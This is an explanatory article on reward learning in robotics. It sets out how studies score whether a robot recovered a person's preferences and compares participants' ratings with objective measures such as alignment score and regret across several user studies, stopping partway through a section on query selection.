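# Subjective ratings and objective reward-recovery scores in studies of robots that learn people's preferences

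## How user studies measure whether a robot learned a person's goal

Reward learning is a branch of robotics in which a robot infers what a person wants from how that person teaches it. The person may guide the robot's arm through a motion, correct a motion halfway, or watch two motions and choose the better one. The robot's software uses this input to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores how good each behaviour is, and the robot then carries out the behaviour with the highest score. Reward learning exists because people find such rules hard to write down. Nearly anyone can see that a robot is carrying a cup of coffee badly, but few could say how many degrees of extra tilt are worth accepting to keep the cup a centimetre farther from a laptop.

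Researchers check in two ways whether a robot learned a person's goal. They ask the people who taught it, using questionnaires, rankings and sometimes a decision about whether to let the robot work alone. They also compute how close the learned reward function is to a reference reward, the reward function that the study treats as the person's true goal. The two checks don't always agree, in large part because they measure different things.

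### Features, weights and rewards

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm has to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop and a person. The software describes each motion by four measurable features: the hand's horizontal distance from the laptop, its horizontal distance from the person, its height above the table, and how upright the mug is. The arm should stay clear of the laptop and the person, keep low, and not spill the coffee.

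A complete motion from start to finish is a trajectory, written $\xi$. In this task it consists of 21 successive poses, and the software adds up each feature over the poses, so that four numbers $\phi(\xi)$ describe the whole motion. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

A large positive weight on laptop distance means that motions score much higher when they stay far from the laptop. A weight near zero means that the laptop makes little difference, and a negative weight on height penalises high motions. Once the features are chosen, the robot learns the person's goal by learning a short list of weights. This drastically simplifies the problem, but someone who dislikes motor noise cannot teach that to a robot whose feature list leaves noise out.

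Only the proportions among the weights affect which motion gets the highest reward. Doubling every weight doubles every reward, so the ranking of the motions stays the same. Researchers therefore usually fix the length of the weight vector. For instance, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) set it to 1 in *Here's What I've Learned*.

### From choices and demonstrations to an estimate

Because the robot starts without weights, its software holds a probability distribution over possible weight vectors, which researchers call the robot's belief. Each answer or demonstration moves probability from some vectors to others. To make these updates, the software needs a model of how people choose. Most of the studies use the noisy-rational model (also called "Boltzmann-rational" or, for pairs, the Bradley–Terry model). It assumes that a person tends to choose the option with more reward but makes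 mistakes, especially when the options are close in reward.

The simplest input is the answer to a query, a question in which the robot shows two or more behaviours and asks which the person prefers. For a query with motions A and B, the probability that someone with weights $w$ chooses A is

$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(A))}{\exp(\beta R(A)) + \exp(\beta R(B))}$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always chooses the option with the higher reward. For a given $\beta$, the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If A's reward is higher by 0.2, the formula gives A a 55% chance of being chosen at $\beta = 1$ and an 88% chance at $\beta = 10$. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) omits $\beta$ from the formula, which is equivalent to setting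 it to 1.

A simplified coffee task illustrates the update. It has two features, laptop clearance and mug uprightness, each ranging from 0 to 1. The person's weights are either laptop-first (0.8, 0.6) or mug-first (0.6, 0.8), and the robot initially assigns each possibility a probability of 50%. The robot shows the person two motions. Motion A, with features (1, 0), stays far from the laptop but spills the coffee. Motion B, with features (0, 1), keeps the mug upright but passes right beside the laptop. With $\beta = 10$, a laptop-first person chooses A with probability 0.88, and a mug-first person chooses it with probability 0.12.

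Suppose the person chooses A. The software multiplies each candidate's current probability by the probability that the person would choose A if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The laptop-first weights now have a probability of 88%, which rises to 98% if the person gives the same answer to the same query again.

Real systems do the same over a continuous range of weights, which they represent with many samples. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) had people teach a simulated robot to lay a table, and kept 2,000 samples, each a list of nine weights. Participants built each pair themselves, with a better arrangement and a worse one, and the software reduced the share of every sample that contradicted the pair.

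Some queries are worth more than others. A common rule for selecting them is information gain, which picks the query whose answer is likely to reduce the uncertainty in the belief most:

$$\text{information gain} = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\left[H(w \mid q)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the second term is the average entropy that remains after the answer $q$. In the small example, the query about A and B has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. If we add a motion C with features (0.7, 0.7), which does fairly well on both features, a query about A and C has an expected gain of only 0.04 bits, because people with either set of weights would mostly choose C. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses information gain to pick the queries in its version of the coffee task.

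Demonstrations fit the same model. A person who guides the arm along one path has in effect chosen that path over all the others they might have shown, so the sum below the line runs over every available alternative $\xi'$:

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp(\beta R(\xi'))}$$

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe the rest of the procedure in *I Know What You Meant*. The software starts from a prior belief, multiplies it by this probability for each demonstration in turn, and rescales. Weights become more probable when they make the demonstrated motions score higher than the alternatives. The result depends on which alternatives the software counts and how it treats lapses of attention. The demonstration study by Merker and colleagues gives each feature its own $\beta$ because a person may pay attention to the mug throughout but forget about the laptop.

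After teaching, the software usually takes the average of the belief as the learned weights, $\hat{w}$. Objective scores compare $\hat{w}$, or the motions it produces, with the reference weights $w^*$.

### Scores that compare weights and scores that compare behaviour

The most direct score is the weight error, the distance between the two lists of weights:

$$\text{weight error} = \lVert \hat{w} - w^* \rVert$$

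In their user study, Jonnavittula and Losey report the distance between the reward weights the robot learned and the person's true weights, with zero being a perfect match. This distance is meaningful only if the two weight vectors have comparable length, since (8, 6) and (0.8, 0.6) rank all motions identically but are 9 units apart.

The alignment score avoids that problem by looking at direction alone. It is the cosine of the angle between the learned and the reference weights:

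$$\text{alignment score} = \frac{\hat{w} \cdot w^*}{\lVert \hat{w} \rVert \, \lVert w^* \rVert}$$

The alignment score equals 1 when the learned and true weight vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it carries the same information as the weight error, because the squared error is twice the difference between 1 and the alignment score.

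Mirenzi and Admoni use the same score, except that they average the alignment over the whole belief instead of scoring the average direction. For example, suppose the reference is (0.8, 0.6) and the belief is split evenly between (0.6, 0.8) and its mirror image across the reference, (0.936, 0.352). The average direction matches the reference and scores 1, although neither candidate is right. Averaging the alignment over the belief gives 0.96, so the remaining uncertainty lowers the robot's score.

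Neither of these scores involves a motion. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, make the point that an alignment score below 1 gives no direct indication of how good the robot's behaviour will be. Regret does. It is the reference reward that the person loses because the robot follows the learned reward:

$$\text{regret} = R^*(\xi^*) - R^*(\hat{\xi})$$

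$R^*$ is the reference reward, $\xi^*$ is the best available motion under it, and $\hat{\xi}$ is the motion the robot picks using its learned weights. The best possible regret is zero. Habibian and colleagues average regret over the belief, as with alignment above, and so do Mirenzi and Admoni. Regret is measured in units of reward, so a regret of 0.2 may be trivial in one task and serious in another.

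Two scores deal with the units. Wilde and colleagues divide the reference reward of the robot's motion by that of the best motion and call the result relative reward. The two studies of the coffee task use normalized reward, which rescales by the range of rewards on offer. In its usual form this is

$$\text{normalized reward} = \frac{\bar{R}^*_{\text{selected}} - R^*_{\min}}{R^*_{\max} - R^*_{\min}}$$

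so that 0 stands for the worst available behaviour and 1 for the best. In simulation, Merker and colleagues let the learned reward rank a test set of 10,000 trajectories, took the top 20, and averaged their reference rewards. A score that averages over 20 trajectories is less at the mercy of one lucky pick.

Tung and colleagues use another measure, reward correlation. They compute the learned reward and the reference reward for a grid of feature values, then take the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two sets of rewards.

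Task success, the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, is a cruder measure than any of these. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants tuned the reward weights for a simulated lunar lander by hand, and the results include the rate of successful landings on the pad alongside the participants' workload ratings. Measuring success requires only a criterion, not reference weights, so it can miss most of what a person cares about. If the criterion is that the mug reaches the far edge of the table, an arm that brushes the laptop on the way still counts as a success.

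### The same weights in two scenes

In the two-feature task, the reference weights might be the laptop-first ones, (0.8, 0.6), while the robot, after a few unlucky answers, has settled on the mug-first weights, (0.6, 0.8). The robot then has the person's priorities in the wrong order. The weight error is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.28$. Since both vectors have length 1, the alignment score is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

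The robot can choose motion A, B or C. These earn 0.8, 0.6 and 0.98 under the reference weights, and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.98 under the learned weights. C earns the most under both, so the robot does what the person would have wanted and regret is 0.

If a box on the table makes C impossible, the robot picks B, because its learned weights score B above A. The person values B at 0.6 and A at 0.8, so the regret is 0.2.

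| Score | C available | C blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Weight error | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Alignment score | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.2 |
| Relative reward | 1 | 0.75 |
| Normalized reward | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation over the available motions | 0.45 | −1 |

The robot has learned the same thing in both columns. Weight error and alignment score stay the same because they ignore the scene, while the behavioural scores change because they depend on it. The behavioural scores also differ in how much they penalise the same mistake, since B earns three quarters of the best available reward but is also the worst available motion. The changes are extreme here because there are only two or three motions. A test set of thousands of trajectories reduces them, and Tung and colleagues' grid of feature values keeps their correlation from depending on a few motions. Any behavioural score still depends on the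 choice of test scenes, and the judgement of a participant who watches the robot in one scene is limited in a similar way, since someone who saw only the table without the box would find nothing to complain about.

### Where the reference reward comes from

Every score in the table depends on $w^*$, so researchers need a value for it. This is easy in a simulation, where they draw a weight vector at random and program an artificial user to answer accordingly, but a real participant's weights are not known in advance.

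Some experimenters assign the goal by telling participants what to teach the robot. In their study with a physical robot arm, Merker and colleagues named four objectives (mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics, away from people) and repeated them before each condition. They wanted every participant to care about all four, so that differences in the results would come from the way the robot asked for help. Tung and colleagues told participants that a robot carrying coffee should avoid passing over electronics, and that a delivery robot should avoid asphalt roads. They worded these instructions to define a reference reward.

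However, an assigned goal rarely determines all the weights. The reference reward in the coffee study gives each of the four features a weight of 1, but a participant who hears four objectives has no particular reason to treat them as equal. In Tung and colleagues' tabletop task, the reference weights before rescaling are −2 for electronics, −1 for path length, and −0.1 each for fruit and accessories. The instruction gives participants a reason to put electronics first, but not to weight them exactly twice as heavily as path length. A participant could follow the instruction faithfully with a slightly different trade-off in mind, and the robot would score lower for learning that trade-off.

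Mirenzi and Admoni specified the goal more completely by showing participants a picture of the correct arrangement of fork, knife and cup around a plate. The picture does not specify how much a misplaced cup matters compared with a misplaced fork.

Participants can instead teach the robot a goal of their own. Wilde and colleagues asked participants to train a robot to serve a drink the way they preferred, paying attention to five things: which drink it served, the orientation of a pan in its way, whether the drink went over the pan or behind it, the height of the path, and the speed. This is much closer to what a robot would face in a home. But nobody can observe the participant's weights, so, as Wilde and colleagues acknowledge, alignment and relative reward do not apply here.

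They used a substitute. Each participant answered ten further queries, chosen at random, which the software did not learn from, and the researchers computed how probable those answers were under the learned belief:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \log \, \mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\left[ P(D_{\text{validation}} \mid w) \right]$$

$D$ is the set of answers the robot learned from, and $D_{\text{validation}}$ is the set the researchers held back. A higher value means better prediction. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that the number has no direct interpretation, so it serves mainly to compare methods, and that it hardly penalizes wrong predictions when the model expects noisy answers. One could add that it tests whether the robot can predict what a person will choose on a screen, which is good evidence about the person's goal but not a direct measure of it.

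Some researchers do not assume a single correct reward function. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the human and the robot each have their own reward function, and the experiment examines what happens when the robot's does or does not come to match the human's.

When researchers assign the goal, they can compute any score they like, but the score measures how well the robot recovered their instruction as conveyed by a participant. If participants use their own goals instead, the robot has to learn what they actually want, and only they can judge whether it did.

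### What participants report

User studies usually measure this with Likert items, which are statements that participants agree or disagree with on a five- or seven-point scale. A single item is unreliable because people read the same sentence differently, so careful studies combine several into one scale. Habibian and colleagues pair each statement with a reversed one. For perceived alignment, or how well the learned behaviour matches what the participant wanted, one item states that the behaviour matched the participant's preferences, and the other states that the robot failed to learn the preferred trajectory. Researchers typically score such a pair on a seven-point scale by reversing the negative item, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and averaging the two. They also check that answers to the items in a scale correlate, usually with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Wilde and colleagues use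 one five-point item, "The displayed trajectory fits my preferences on the task", which participants rated after seeing the best motion under the learned reward.

Other scales cover trust, satisfaction and ease. Jonnavittula and Losey showed participants what the robot had learned, then asked them to rate on five seven-point scales whether the robot had learned the objective, whether its behaviour was intuitive, whether it had gone beyond the demonstrations in the right direction, whether it seemed trustworthy enough to deploy, and whether they would use the method again. Tung and colleagues asked participants how easy it was to choose between the trajectories they were shown. After each of their turns, participants in Mirenzi and Admoni's study rated how much the robot had learned about the place of each object.

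Most of these studies measure effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the 1980s that asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six answers into one workload score, but they do not all use the same range. Tung and colleagues report typical values around 2, while Merker and colleagues report values in the high twenties, so readers can compare workload between methods within a study but not across studies.

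In a forced choice, participants try all the methods and then name the one they preferred overall. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues had participants rank four conditions instead. Both formats avoid the problem of participants giving everything a 5 or a 6. But they also combine ease, interest, novelty and the quality of the result into a single judgment, and only the participants' comments can help separate these factors.

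A deployment decision, in which the participant stops teaching and lets the robot act alone, is a behavior rather than a self-report like the measures above. In one of their tasks, Habibian and colleagues offered this option at each of up to twelve queries and recorded when participants took it. They compared that moment with the first query at which the robot's regret had fallen below a threshold. This measure is closer to practical trust than a questionnaire answer about trustworthiness, because a participant who stops too early gets a badly trained robot and one who stops too late wastes effort. However, both mistakes have only minor consequences in a laboratory.

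Ratings of perceived alignment concern the result of the teaching, while ratings of ease and workload concern the teaching itself. This difference is easy to miss when a paper summarises its "subjective results". Participants in *CRED* rated workload and how easy the comparisons were. Those in *Asking Smarter Questions* rated whether the queries were easy to answer, whether they understood the purpose of the queries, and whether they could express what the robot needed to learn. They then filled in the workload questionnaire and ranked the conditions. Neither set of scales measured whether the robot's final behaviour was what the participant wanted, so participants could give favourable ratings even if the robot had learned the wrong thing.

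### Four combinations of rating and score

A subjective rating and an objective score can each be high or low. "High" and "low" are relative, because most of these studies compare one teaching method with another and have no fixed pass mark.

If the subjective ratings and the reward-recovery score are both high, the simplest interpretation is that the robot learned the goal and the person could tell. This holds only if participants rated the learned behaviour. If they rated only ease or workload, high scores mean that the method worked and that people liked using it.

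A high rating with a low score has several possible explanations. Perhaps the participant saw only scenes in which the wrong weights did no harm, like the table on which motion C was available. Perhaps they overlooked a flaw or were being polite to the experimenter. The reference reward can also cause the mismatch, since a participant who ignores the assigned goal and teaches their own preference may get a robot that suits them perfectly but scores badly. Tung and colleagues suspect that some outliers in their tabletop task come from participants who did not follow the instructions, but they have no ratings of the learned behaviour to show whether those participants were satisfied with it.

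In the reverse case, the person gives a low rating but the robot's score is high. The robot may have learned the goal when the person had no way to see this, for example because its last queries still included plainly wrong motions. The teaching may have been so tiring or confusing that the person rated everything else lower too. Or the person may have noticed a real problem that isn't covered by the feature list, such as a jerky movement near their face. Even a perfect score wouldn't reflect that problem, because the reference reward omits it too.

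A low subjective rating and a low reward-recovery score together usually mean that learning failed and the person noticed. Too few queries, careless answers, a poor model of how people choose, or instructions that the participant misread can all produce this result, so the two scores alone do not identify the cause.

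## Studies in which users' ratings and reward scores agree

In user studies of new ways to teach robots, the new method often recovers the goal better and gets higher ratings from participants. This happened in three studies from 2020 to 2022 and one from March 2026, although they used different kinds of teaching and different scores. The researchers assigned the goal in all four, and in the three older studies participants saw what the robot had learned before they rated it.

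### Ratings of what the robot learned

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, had people teach a robot arm by pushing it. The arm carried a cup and started with the wrong reward function, so that it tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or passed over a laptop. The usual way to handle a push was impedance control, in which the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Losey and colleagues' software treated the push as information. It worked out the path that the push implied, compared the features of that path with those of the planned one, and moved the weights in the direction of the difference:

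$$\hat{w}_{\text{new}} = \hat{w}_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left[\phi(\xi_{\text{pushed}}) - \phi(\xi_{\text{planned}})\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If a push lowers the arm, the weight on height falls, and the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task.

Ten people from UC Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, taught three tasks, each with one weight to fix, twice with a robot that learned and twice with one that used impedance control. Participants saw the desired motion beforehand and were asked to produce it with as little pushing as possible. With the learning robot, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the arm's motion came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). Their ratings also favored the learning robot. On a seven-point scale, the average score for how well the robot understood what they wanted was 1.70 with impedance control and 5.10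 with learning. The averages were 1.25 and 5.10 for low effort, and 1.80 and 4.80 for collaboration.

Force and pushing time measure the participant's effort rather than what the robot learned. The error in the motion is also an imperfect measure of learning, because the researchers computed it from the actual motion, which included the effect of the participant's pushes. A determined participant could keep the error low by holding the impedance robot on the right path by hand.

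Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode". The predictability result makes the other ratings more believable, since people who simply liked the learning robot might have rated it higher on everything.

High ratings could mean only that the robot copied what people showed it. Jonnavittula and Losey separated copying from learning the goal by choosing tasks that participants could not demonstrate properly. Ten students used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. In one task, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to drop rubbish in a bin, but the students could control only the position of its hand. In another, random noise disturbed the arm while they stacked a marker. In a third, they carried coffee across the table, and the cup tilted as the arm moved.

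A robot that assumes people can demonstrate any motion will infer that someone who spills coffee meant to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey's method compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler motions: noisy versions of it, versions that need fewer joystick commands, and versions with steadier commands.

The choice of alternatives can reverse what the robot learns. Suppose a person's best attempt keeps 25% of the coffee in the cup, and the robot initially gives equal probability to two goals, rewarding the fraction of coffee kept and rewarding the fraction spilled. With $\beta = 10$, if the robot compares the attempt with motions that keep 0, 50, 75 and 100% of the coffee, it becomes 99% sure that the person wanted to spill. If the only alternative is to spill everything, it becomes 92% sure that the person wanted to keep the coffee. With no alternatives, the demonstration is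 equally likely under every goal, so the robot learns nothing.

The students gave three to five demonstrations per task. Jonnavittula and Losey compared their new method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which counts every possible motion as an alternative, and with a method that counts only noisy versions of the demonstrations. The new method had lower average weight error and regret than either. After seeing what each robot had learned, the students rated the new method higher on all five scales, including whether they would trust the robot enough to deploy it (p < 0.01). One student called it "by far the best and the only one I would trust".

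The Bayesian baseline reproduced the students' own clumsy motions, yet the students rated it below a robot that departed from those motions. They must have been judging the robots by the goal rather than by their own demonstrations. This makes the agreement between ratings and reward scores more informative here than in the pushing study, though the students had the advantage that anyone can recognise an upright cup.

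Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, did not use a feature list. Their reward function is a neural network that starts with no knowledge of the task. It learns from demonstrations, corrections and rankings together, by scoring what the person provided higher than slightly altered versions of it.

Fifteen people took part, in three groups of five. One group taught the robot to carry a cup close to the table, another to keep its distance from the person, and another to scoop and pour. Participants chose where in a marked region the motion should end, but the researchers set the rest of the goal. Each participant taught all four algorithms from scratch, giving each algorithm six inputs. Mehta and Losey's method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. Behaviour cloning,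 which copies the person's actions directly, received six demonstrations, as did AIRL, which infers a reward function by training the robot until its motions resemble the person's. The remaining baseline, from research on Atari games, received two demonstrations and four preferences.

Participants watched the robot's final motion before they filled in the questionnaire. The choice of algorithm affected both regret, F(3, 12) = 6.94, and ratings of whether the robot had learned the task, F(3, 42) = 11.98. F compares the variation between algorithms with the variation left over, and the numbers in brackets are its degrees of freedom. When $n$ people each try $k$ methods, the standard test has

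$$k - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad (k-1)(n-1)$$

degrees of freedom. With four methods, 15 people give 3 and 42, while five people give 3 and 12. The ratings test therefore fits the full 15 participants, and the regret test fits only five. Mehta and Losey do not explain the difference. It may come from the grouping, since 12 is also the result of lining up the three groups as if the same five people had taught all three tasks. A test that kept all 15 people separate and allowed for their groups would have 36.

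Measured by partial eta squared, the algorithm had a larger effect on regret than on the ratings, even though F was larger for the ratings. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that the algorithm accounts for after removing stable differences between people, and it works out at 0.63 for regret and 0.46 for the ratings.

The ratings and regret scores agree less closely in the follow-up comparisons. Participants rated the new method a better learner than all three baselines, but its regret was significantly lower than that of all three only in the task of keeping away from the person. In the other two tasks, its regret was significantly lower than that of AIRL and the Atari method, but not that of behaviour cloning.

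When asked which method they would use again, participants favoured the new one over AIRL and the Atari method, but not significantly over behaviour cloning. Teaching and training took about 10 minutes with the new method and with behaviour cloning, and more than 15 with the other two. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that impatience could explain this preference. Impatience cannot explain the ratings of learning, because behaviour cloning was just as quick but was rated lower. Ratings of ease and flexibility did not differ between the methods.

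### Ratings of the questions

In *CRED*, participants taught the robot only by answering queries. The method samples contrasting weights from the robot's belief, plans the best motion for each, and looks for the pair of motions with the highest information gain. It also rearranges the objects on the simulated table, or changes the surface of the simulated roads, until it finds a scene in which the answer would be especially informative.

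Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two other ways of producing queries. One picks from randomly generated motions in randomly varied scenes. The other stays in a fixed scene and shows variations on the robot's current best guess. Twenty-five participants answered six queries per task, with these median results:

| Measure | CRED | Random motions | Best-guess motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
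| Reward correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED came first on every measure. Its advantage in reward correlation was statistically significant except against random motions in the tabletop task.

If the study had compared only the two baselines, however, its ratings and scores would have disagreed. Random motions recovered the reward better than best-guess motions, but participants found them harder to choose between and more tiring. The evidence for this reversal is only a difference in medians. Tung and colleagues point out that the random motions do not have to reach the goal, which exposes the robot to a wider range of features but also leaves people puzzling over what they are looking at.

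Tung and colleagues later ran the learned rewards on physical robots for a video, but their procedure did not include showing participants the result. The questionnaire covered only the queries, so the agreement is between how well the robot learned and how pleasant it was to teach. This is a weaker kind of agreement than in the three older studies.

### Weak baselines and large differences

Ratings and reward scores easily agree when one of the methods barely works. The impedance robot could not change its reward function, so a participant who gave it high marks for understanding would have been wrong. Its low ratings confirm that people can tell a robot that learns from one that doesn't, which is useful to know but is an easy test. Jonnavittula and Losey designed their tasks around the limitation that the Bayesian baseline does not account for.

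With only six inputs to learn from, the baselines in Mehta and Losey's study produced noisy, inconsistent motions, and anyone watching could see when a robot missed the goal region. In simulation, Mehta and Losey also tested a stronger competitor, a Bayesian method that already knew the relevant features, and its regret was about the same as their own method's (p = 0.548). They left it out of the user study because they wanted to test robots with no prior knowledge of the task. If they had included it, participants might have noticed little difference between the two methods.

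Dylan Losey also co-authored the three older studies, and they use similar questionnaires, so they are weaker evidence than three results from unconnected laboratories would be.

Losey and colleagues ran a second experiment with a competent baseline. Twelve people corrected two robots that both learned from pushes. One updated all its weights after every push. The other updated only the weight of the feature that the push had changed most, because someone who pushes the arm down may tilt the cup by accident.

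When both the height and the cup angle needed fixing, the robot that updated one weight at a time ended with a better alignment score and lower regret. When only the height was wrong, its alignment score was no better, and its final plan was farther from the right height. Across both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction. The robots did not differ overall in the regret of the motions they carried out, or in how much force or time participants used.

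Participants thought this robot interpreted their corrections better (p = 0.031) and needed less undoing (p < 0.01), but they did not feel they had been more successful in teaching it the task. Although the agreement is now partial, each rating followed the score that measured the same thing. Reports of undoing matched the count of wrong updates. Rated success matched the regret of the motion that participants had watched, not the learned weights, which they could not see. The researchers told participants how each robot interpreted corrections, which may have influenced their answers about misinterpretation.

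*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) reported similarly mixed results from an earlier experiment with physical corrections. It compared a robot that learned less from pushes its known features could not explain with a baseline that learned from every push. The first robot had lower regret when the pushes were irrelevant to its features (p = 0.001) and did as well as the baseline when they were relevant. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the first robot, but their ratings of whether the robot did the task the way they wanted did not differ significantly between the two.

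A large difference between robots is not enough to make users' ratings agree with reward scores if participants have nothing to compare their robot with. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024), 26 people in two groups taught a simulated robot to navigate a grid. One group watched examples of what the robot could and could not do after each round of teaching. Every robot in that group learned to reach a goal from every starting square, but four robots in the other group never did.

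The two groups nevertheless gave similar ratings for satisfaction, understanding of the robot, their own teaching and mental demand. Participants who had watched the examples predicted the robot's behaviour more accurately but did not rate their understanding higher. Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to each participant experiencing only one condition. They add that people may have judged the final result, and all but one of the robots ended above 80% on the performance measure.

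In the four studies where ratings and scores agreed, each participant tried every method. Someone who rates a robot just after trying a worse one can compare the two. At home, a person would normally have only one robot and nothing to compare it with, so the agreement in these studies probably overstates how reliably an owner would notice that a robot had learned badly.

### Averages and individuals

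All of these results compare averages. They show that the method with the better average score also had the better average rating, which leaves open whether the people with the better robots were the ones who gave the better ratings. In the following invented example, four participants switch from an old teaching method to a new one:

| Participant | Change in alignment score | Change in rating |
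|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | +1 |
| 3 | +0.1 | +3 |
| 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Average | +0.2 | +2 |

The average reward score and the average rating both rise, so a paper would report that the new method improved learning and that users preferred it. But the correlation between the two changes is −1. The person whose robot improved most noticed no improvement, and the most enthusiastic person's robot was no better than before. The averages may be good enough for choosing between two methods, but they are weak evidence of whether one satisfied person's robot is ready to work alone.

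*Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a statistic that estimates how closely two measures vary together within individuals, given at least two measurements of each person. One way to compute it is to subtract each person's averages from their scores and ratings and then correlate what remains. This removes the effect of habits such as rating everything a 6. Bakdash and Marusich warn that ordinary correlations on pooled or averaged data can mislead, because the pattern between people may differ from the pattern within them.

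Even this statistic can mislead when people compare two methods. In the example it is +0.23, not −1, because each person's two measurements also include the average difference between the methods. To find out whether people can tell how well their own robot learned, a researcher has to remove that difference, for instance by correlating the changes, as above.

None of the four papers reports a correlation between ratings and reward scores, and their small samples would have made one hard to interpret. With ten participants, an observed correlation of 0.5 between changes in ratings and changes in reward scores is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.9.

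Mirenzi and Admoni collected data that could show much more clearly whether ratings and reward scores agree. Their 101 participants took turns with a simulated co-teacher and rated the robot's progress after each of their own turns. An alignment score can be calculated from the software's belief at the same moments, so one could check turn by turn whether the ratings rose when the robot had learned more. The published results include alignment and regret for each method, but not how they relate to the ratings.

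Research on other kinds of human–robot interaction gives some reason not to assume that such a check would succeed. *Alleviating Interview Stress* (2026) compared changes in self-reported anxiety with changes in facial expression among people who practised job interviews with a robot. The correlation between changes in anxiety and changes in fearful expressions was weak and not significant (r = 0.255). The two measures moved in the same direction for 67.9% of participants, while chance alone would give about half if rises and falls were equally common. However, facial expression is not a reference reward, and neither measure is clearly the correct one.

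In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants trusted the robot more when a larger share of its remarks acknowledged their feelings (r = 0.53 on one trust scale and 0.65 on another). Trust was not related to task success in the same way, and the researchers concluded that participants had mainly judged the quality and tone of the interaction.

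## A robot that had learned before its users would deploy it

In the studies above, people mostly noticed when a robot had learned badly. But a robot can also have a good estimate of what someone wants while that person still thinks it is confused. This happened in a study by Habibian and colleagues, in which a physical robot arm asked people to choose between motions. The robot's regret typically fell below the researchers' threshold after two to four answers, yet participants answered all twelve queries and never chose to let it work alone. They deployed a second robot, which picked its queries by a different rule, after about six answers.

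### Why an efficient query can look confused

In the paper's main example, a robot is learning to put away dishes. The features are the dish's final distance from the stack and the height at which the arm carries it. The robot has learned from earlier answers that dishes belong on the stack, but it has not yet learned how high to carry them.

Information gain, which Merker and colleagues also use to keep the number of comparisons low, measures only how much the robot will learn from an answer, not what the person concludes from watching. The robot might therefore show one motion that stays near the table and stacks the dish, and another that stays high and never reaches the stack. The person's answer helps the robot learn about height, but to the person, the robot seems not to have learned where dishes go, even after several answers.

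A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot considers two kinds of people equally likely. Both give stacking distance a weight of −0.8. One gives height a weight of −0.6 and wants dishes carried low, and the other gives it +0.6 and wants them carried high. Three motions are available:

| Motion | Stacking distance | Average height |
|---|---|---|
| A: low, onto the stack | 0 | 0.2 |
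| B: high throughout, misses the stack | 1 | 1 |
| C: high, then down onto the stack | 0 | 0.8 |

Habibian and colleagues' model of how people choose has no $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. The model also allows the answer "I don't know", which this example leaves out. When offered A and B, the low-carry person picks A 78% of the time and the high-carry person 58% of the time. Both favor A because both want the dish stacked, but the low-carry person picks it more often, so the answer gives 0.035 bits of information. When offered A and C, they pick A 59% and 41% of the time, and the answer gives 0.023 bits. The information-gain rule therefore chooses A and B, the pair that hides what the robot has learned about the stack.

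It does so because B differs from A in height more than C does. When the robot expects noisy answers, a large difference in the uncertain feature is useful even if another feature also changes. With $\beta = 10$ the order reverses. A and B yield 0.02 bits, because almost everyone would pick the stacked dish, while A and C yield 0.82. So information gain does not always lead to muddled queries.

The limited set of pairs was another source of confusion in the experiments. For each task, the robot chose from only 100 to 200 pairs, which the researchers made by adding random noise to a starting motion and pairing the results at random. Pairs made this way will usually differ in several features at once, so the robot may often have had no pair to show that differed in only one.

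### Adding the person's view to the score

To choose queries that a person can interpret correctly, the robot needs a model of what people infer from them. Habibian and colleagues start by summarising what the robot has learned. For each weight vector in the belief, the software finds the best motion and records its features. The averages of these features, $\mu$, describe what the robot would do if deployed now, and their standard deviations, $\sigma$, show which parts of the task the robot is still uncertain about. Together, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ form the summary $z^*$.

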